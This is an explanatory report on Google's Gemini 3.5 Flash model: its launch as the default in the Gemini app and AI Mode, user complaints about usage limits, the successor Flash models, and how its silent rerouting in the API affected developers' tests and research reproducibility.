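On Alphabet's 22 July earnings call, analysts asked Pichai whether Google had fallen behind. He replied that its models were still at the frontier in many ways but needed to improve in some areas, and that "coding and agentic coding is an example of that", according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026).

Two months earlier, Google had launched 3.5 Flash, calling it its strongest agentic and coding model yet. Both statements can be true, because a model can be Google's best and still trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Pichai had already admitted in May, on the podcast Hard Fork, that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding. He blamed the lack of a developer product that would have supplied useful data on how developers work.

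In July Pichai gave a different reason. He told analysts that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" and that Google was training Gemini 4 to provide one. A base model is the network produced by pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Later training can improve its skills but doesn't usually make it larger. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* includes his fuller answer, that Google needed this larger base model to compete at the level of the next frontier models.

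Size can't have been the only obstacle in coding. Six weeks after the call, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Shao reports passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, the same as Claude Opus 5. This is only one test, but it suggests Google could make large gains in coding without waiting for Gemini 4.

Pichai also defended the Flash line on commercial grounds, saying demand was high because the models hit "the sweet spot of performance and cost". This argument was harder to make for 3.5 Flash than for its cheaper successor, which Google had released the day before.

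### What ordinary users thought

There is little evidence from people who used 3.5 Flash in the Gemini app, and most of it concerns usage limits. Around the launch, Google began basing these limits on computing power rather than the number of prompts. Google (2026) explained on its support site that the amount each prompt used depended on its complexity, the features involved and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshed every five hours until the user reached a weekly limit.

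Subscribers complained almost immediately about the new usage limits. In *Feedback regarding the new compute-based quota limit on Gemini Advanced*, a paying user who used to get 100 prompts a day described being cut off after five. Another subscriber lost a five-hour allowance to one failed video, according to Android Authority's *Gemini user hits 5-hour usage cap after a single prompt, Google responds*.

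Google reset everyone's limits a day after the backlash and permanently tripled them for all paid tiers, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Mowshowitz describes the tripling as a change to Antigravity, where one developer had estimated that the weekly allowance lasted 45 to 60 minutes. On 29 May, Google also capped how much of the allowance a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026).

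These complaints provide little evidence about the quality of 3.5 Flash. One was about video, and the cap applied to a different model. None came from AI Mode, where people get answers without choosing a model and have little reason to know which one wrote them.

The Gemini app grew from 750 million monthly users in February to 950 million by July, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). The new default model didn't drive people away in large numbers, but the app could have grown for many other reasons, so these figures don't show how well the model was received.

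### Which complaints Google acknowledged

Of the complaints about 3.5 Flash, Google most clearly acknowledged its wordiness. Its 21 July changelog entry for Gemini 3.6 Flash describes the new model as "resolving developer feedback around output verbosity". In the accompanying post, Google said it had built 3.6 Flash directly on feedback from 3.5 Flash users. The new model's lower price, fewer tool calls and promised reduction in unwanted edits and loops, which 9to5Google (2026) also reported, all addressed common complaints.

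Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* warned developers to check that the model's shorter working style (its new "step conciseness") didn't make it stop before finishing a job.

Google took longer to address the complaint that the model never asked for help. In August, it said that Gemini 3.7 Flash "better adapts to roadblocks, clarifies intent when needed", according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). The claimed improvements closely match the problems Tenobrus and Withers had raised in May.

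The changelog entries for 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash don't mention factual errors.

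## How did it become Google's default, and what replaced it?

Google made 3.5 Flash the default in the Gemini app and AI Mode on the day it released the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash replaced it in the app about nine weeks later. As of 2 September 2026, Google had not announced a newer default for AI Mode. Developers lost access to 3.5 Flash through the Gemini API on 8 October, but Google Cloud still offered it to business customers in mid-November.

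### What a default decides

Free users of AI Mode got the default model and couldn't choose another, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*, published on 2 September. If Google changed the default, it changed the model for all of them.

9to5Google (2025) reported that in December 2025 Google was giving everyone who used AI Mode in the US, including free users, the option of Gemini 3 Pro. It's unclear when Google withdrew that option, so some Americans may still have been able to avoid 3.5 Flash in May.

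The Gemini app had a menu of models, so the default mattered less there, but people who never opened the menu still got it.

### Why Google runs Search on Flash models

Search Engine Journal explains that Google uses Flash models in AI Mode because they respond faster and cost less to run. Google distils each new generation into a Flash version for its products by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It's uncertain how well this describes 3.5 Flash, since its model card lists only Gemini 3 Flash as its base.

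In Batra's test in May, 3.5 Flash wrote a 400-word essay in less than half the time 3.1 Pro needed and, at list prices, for less than half the cost. If a billion people each asked for ten such essays a month, the monthly bill would be $190 million with 3.5 Flash and $400 million with 3.1 Pro. The real sums are probably much lower, because Google pays its own running costs rather than list prices and many answers are shorter. But even a small saving per answer is worth a lot at that volume.

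Questions in AI Mode are also about three times as long as ordinary searches, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The site describes each change of default as a move towards speed and low cost, but the change in May fits that description poorly because 3.5 Flash had three times the list price of Gemini 3 Flash, which it replaced. Either Google's own costs rose by much less than its prices, or it decided that better answers justified the extra cost.

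### How many people it reached

PPC Land reports that Google made 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode on 19 May 2026, by which time AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and operated in nearly 200 countries. The Gemini app had 750 million monthly users in February and 950 million by July.

These figures can't be added together to count the users of Gemini 3.5 Flash, because many people use both products. AI Mode reached a billion users while Gemini 3 Flash was the default, and the app's February figure also predates the launch of 3.5 Flash. Monthly figures include people who opened the product only once, and some users chose another model. Gemini 3.5 Flash probably answered questions from hundreds of millions of people, but the published figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

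AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are a separate feature. Google made Gemini 3 the default there on 27 January, and its May launch post mentions only AI Mode.

### The rollout to developers and businesses

Developers name a model in each Gemini API request. The name gemini-3.5-flash refers to one particular model, while gemini-flash-latest is an alias that Google can point to any Flash model. According to Google's API changelog, the alias had pointed to Gemini 3 Flash since 21 January, and Google moved it to 3.5 Flash on 19 May.

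Programs that used the alias therefore switched models without any change to their code. On the same day, their price per token tripled and their default thinking level dropped from high to medium. Programs that specified Gemini 3 Flash by name were unaffected.

On 1 June, Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 models and told developers to use 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite instead. It withdrew 3.5 Flash a little over four months later.

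Google released 3.5 Flash to businesses through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the Google Cloud service for building agents, and the Gemini Enterprise app. It described the model as available in both, but not as the default. NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents, moved to Gemini 3.5 on 8 June, according to PPC Land.

3.5 Flash was still the default in CodeMender, Google's security agent, on 18 August, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The default was 3.7 Flash by 27 August and became 3.8 Flash on 16 September.

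### What free users of the app got

Free users could also make the model think for longer. Around the launch, Google began adding two thinking levels, Standard and Extended, to the app. In early June it opened them to free and paying users on the web, Android and iOS. Android Authority's *Google brings Gemini's 'Extended' thinking to everyone, no subscription needed* warned that Extended could use up an allowance faster without necessarily giving a better answer.

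The size of that allowance depended on the plan. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a help page, sets out the limits that applied from 17 May:

| Plan | Usage limit, compared with a free account |
|---|---|
| Free | 1× |
| AI Plus | 2× |
| AI Pro | 4× |
| AI Ultra | 20× or 80×, depending on the subscription |

Google doesn't publish the size of the free allowance. Since longer chats and harder questions used more of it, a free user couldn't know in advance how many questions it would cover. Google applied the same system to users under 18 from 24 July.

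### The models that followed

Google released three more Flash models in the fifteen weeks after 3.5 Flash, then moved on to Gemini 4. They reached Google's products at different times:

| Model | Gemini API (2026) | Gemini app | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Default from 19 May | Default from 19 May |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Open to everyone from 21 July | Not mentioned at launch |
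| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | In chats from late on 13 August | An option from 14 August, in English only |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers from 2 September | An option for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers from 2 September |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Not mentioned in the API notes | Not mentioned in the API notes |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the closest thing to a Flash model in the new generation, although Google dropped the Flash name. Google presents it as a fast, efficient model for everyday coding and agent work and publishes advice on moving to it from 3.8 Flash. Managed Agents ran on 3.5 Flash when Google introduced the service in May, but Hydrogen is now the default for the service's Antigravity agent, according to the copy of Google's changelog in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

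### When it stopped being the default in the app

Gemini 3.6 Flash appears to have replaced 3.5 Flash as the default on 21 July. Google said that day that 3.6 Flash was available to everyone in the Gemini app, but did not call it the default. The same day, iPhone in Canada's *Google Upgrades Gemini App and Search With Faster New AI* (2026) described it as the replacement for the model from earlier in the year.

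The latest plausible date for Gemini 3.5 Flash losing its default status in the app is 13 August. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets 3.7 Flash & setting to turn off corner media watermarks* (2026), 3.7 Flash replaced 3.6 Flash late that day in the app's menu, which also listed 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash had already gone from the menu. It was therefore the app's default for nine weeks if that period ended on 21 July, and for just over twelve weeks at most.

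### When it stopped being the default in AI Mode

The end date for 3.5 Flash in AI Mode is unknown. In its July announcement, Google said only that 3.5 Flash-Lite was "rolling out in Google Search". It didn't specify which part of Search, which countries or what share of questions. Google's own list of where people could use 3.6 Flash doesn't include Search, though the headline in iPhone in Canada could suggest that the model went there too.

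Google added the next two models to AI Mode as options. When it added 3.8 Flash on 2 September, neither the launch post nor the message from Robby Stein, who runs product for Google Search, mentioned a new default. Search Engine Journal treated 3.5 Flash as the most recent default and said the next thing to watch was whether 3.8 Flash would replace it.

Google had announced the previous two changes, in December and May. Assuming it would have announced a third, 3.5 Flash was the default in AI Mode for at least fifteen weeks, much longer than in the app. But Google could have switched models without announcing it. The subscriber menu also had an "Auto" setting, and Stein didn't say which model that setting used.

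The API changelog is for outside developers. Google can stop selling access to a model and still run it in its own products, so the model's removal from the API doesn't show whether Google replaced it there.

### Free app users moved down a tier

On 9 October, the Gemini app stopped letting free users choose a model. It put them on "Auto", as Li reported in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels* (2026). The table on Google's help page lists only Flash-Lite for people without a plan. AI Plus subscribers were to keep Flash but lose Pro.

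Google doesn't give a version number for Flash-Lite there. Mehta (2026) calls it 3.5 Flash-Lite in the main text of *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, but the summary at the top has 3.1. Before the downgrade, free users could use 3.6 Flash or something newer.

If free users had 3.5 Flash-Lite in October, their model was weaker than the one Google had given them in May. Flash-Lite scored about 22 points lower than 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the second version of GDPval-AA, which tests office tasks, Flash-Lite scored 1140 and 3.5 Flash scored 1349. By the usual Elo formula, Flash-Lite would win about 23% of comparisons between the two.

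These tests measure agent work, which is a small part of what people do in a free chat app, so the difference was probably less obvious in ordinary use. Flash-Lite also beat Gemini 3 Flash, the default before May, at changing large codebases and operating a computer. On the same day, Google gave everyone, including free users, a choice of low, medium or high effort.

### The end in the Gemini API

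On 8 October, Google deprecated 3.5 Flash in the Gemini API and removed it from the menu in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Requests for gemini-3.5-flash now go automatically to 3.6 Flash. Google advised developers to update the model name in their code to 3.6 Flash or 3.8 Flash.

"Deprecated" is too weak a word for what happened. As of December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a deprecation as an announcement that support has ended and that the model will soon be shut down, meaning turned off completely. Here the model became unavailable on the same day as the announcement, although its name kept working.

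Google had done something similar with Gemini 3 Pro in March, after eleven days' notice. It gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash four weeks' notice in November, and users of Gemini 4 Argon two weeks' notice in December. The changelog contains no earlier warning for 3.5 Flash, although Google may have contacted developers in other ways.

There had been hints. On 1 September, Google added a more economical way of processing long videos to 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not to 3.5 Flash. On 18 September, it recommended 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash for new projects.

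Gemini 3.5 Flash lasted 142 days in the API. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google deprecated at the same time, lasted only 56 days. The much older Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, outlasted both, and Google kept serving it until 1 December 2026.

Google didn't say why it withdrew 3.5 Flash. It had restricted the 2.5 models to existing users in September to keep enough capacity, so a shortage of computing power may have played a part. Running two models that do nearly the same job is also hard to justify when the newer one is cheaper and generally better.

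### A different schedule on Google Cloud

Google Cloud sets its own retirement dates for models on its Agent Platform. According to a footnote on its page for Gemini 3.6 Flash, those dates apply only to that platform, and a model may remain available in the Gemini API afterwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash instead remained available on the Agent Platform after it was retired from the Gemini API.

On 19 October, eleven days after the Gemini API stopped serving 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud moved fine-tuning of the model, which lets companies train their own versions, out of preview. On 16 November, it listed 3.5 Flash among the models that customers could run at half price when they didn't need the answer immediately. Google Cloud didn't announce an end to the model in its release notes from 30 September to 23 November.

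That autumn, requests for gemini-3.5-flash through the Gemini API went to 3.6 Flash, while Google Cloud still listed the original 3.5 Flash.

Google Cloud also had different rules for retiring models. In late May, when it had no retirement date for 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud said that it would block new access a month before a model's retirement. After retirement, requests would typically return an error. This is more disruptive than rerouting requests, but it makes clear that the service has changed.

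Parts of 3.5 Flash may stay in use longer in other products. Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, on 3.5 Flash and released a preview on Google Cloud on 27 October.

### What rerouting does to a developer's tests

Rerouting is convenient for many developers. If Google had turned the model off, an online shop that used it to answer customers would have stopped answering them on 8 October. Rerouting instead gave the shop a newer model that did better on most tests.

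Replacing the model causes trouble when a program depends on exactly how the old one behaved. Suppose the shop's developer uses 3.5 Flash to sort emails into refunds, complaints and questions, and checks it every night against 500 emails that staff have sorted by hand. On 7 October it gets 480 right, and on 9 October it gets 465. The code, the emails and the model's name haven't changed, so the developer could easily spend a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

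This can happen even when a model improves overall, because it may still get worse at one company's task. A developer who relied on another Gemini model made the same point in the forum thread *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The developer's system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes in its answers were "a serious risk to the entire system".

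Some requests may have failed outright. Google Cloud listed several changes in 3.6 Flash that could break older programs:

- **Temperature**, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, no longer has any effect. The model ignores the setting. Two related settings, top-K and top-P, have stopped working in the same way.
- **Penalties for repetition** cause an error.
- **Prefilled answers**, where the developer writes the first few words of the model's reply to force a certain format, also cause an error.

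The ignored temperature setting is worse for testing than an error, which the developer will notice. Developers often set temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable, and if the model ignores this, the same email could land in different categories on different nights. Google may have adjusted rerouted requests to avoid some of these problems, but it didn't mention this in the changelog.

The deprecation notice also doesn't state the price of rerouted requests. In later notices, Google said it would charge the new model's rates, which would have lowered the bill in this case.

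### What it does to research

Researchers need the same model to repeat a published result. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so researchers can keep a copy indefinitely. Google never released the weights of 3.5 Flash, so outsiders can use it only while Google serves it.

Repeating CLASHarness, the test with conflicting reports from other agents, could mislead a researcher. If they ran the original code through the Gemini API in November, at high thinking and with the model name gemini-3.5-flash, they should expect a pass rate of about 18.5%, six times the published 3.0%. They might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the first team had made a mistake.

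Search Engine Journal advises people who study AI Mode's answers to record the model's name with every test. This helps when a menu offers several models, but it wouldn't reveal the change of 8 October, because the name in the request stayed the same. Researchers also need to record the date and whether they used the Gemini API or Google Cloud. For the free version of AI Mode, they can record only the date, because no menu identifies the model.

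Even before October, the name may not always have referred to the same system. In June, a developer reported in *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404* that many requests for the model failed with an error about a missing internal build, while others succeeded. The developer suspected that Google was spreading requests over several builds and had withdrawn one of them. This is one person's inference, and the builds may have differed only in the software around the same model. But outsiders couldn't check, so a small difference between two sets of results from summer 2026 could have come from differences on Google's servers.
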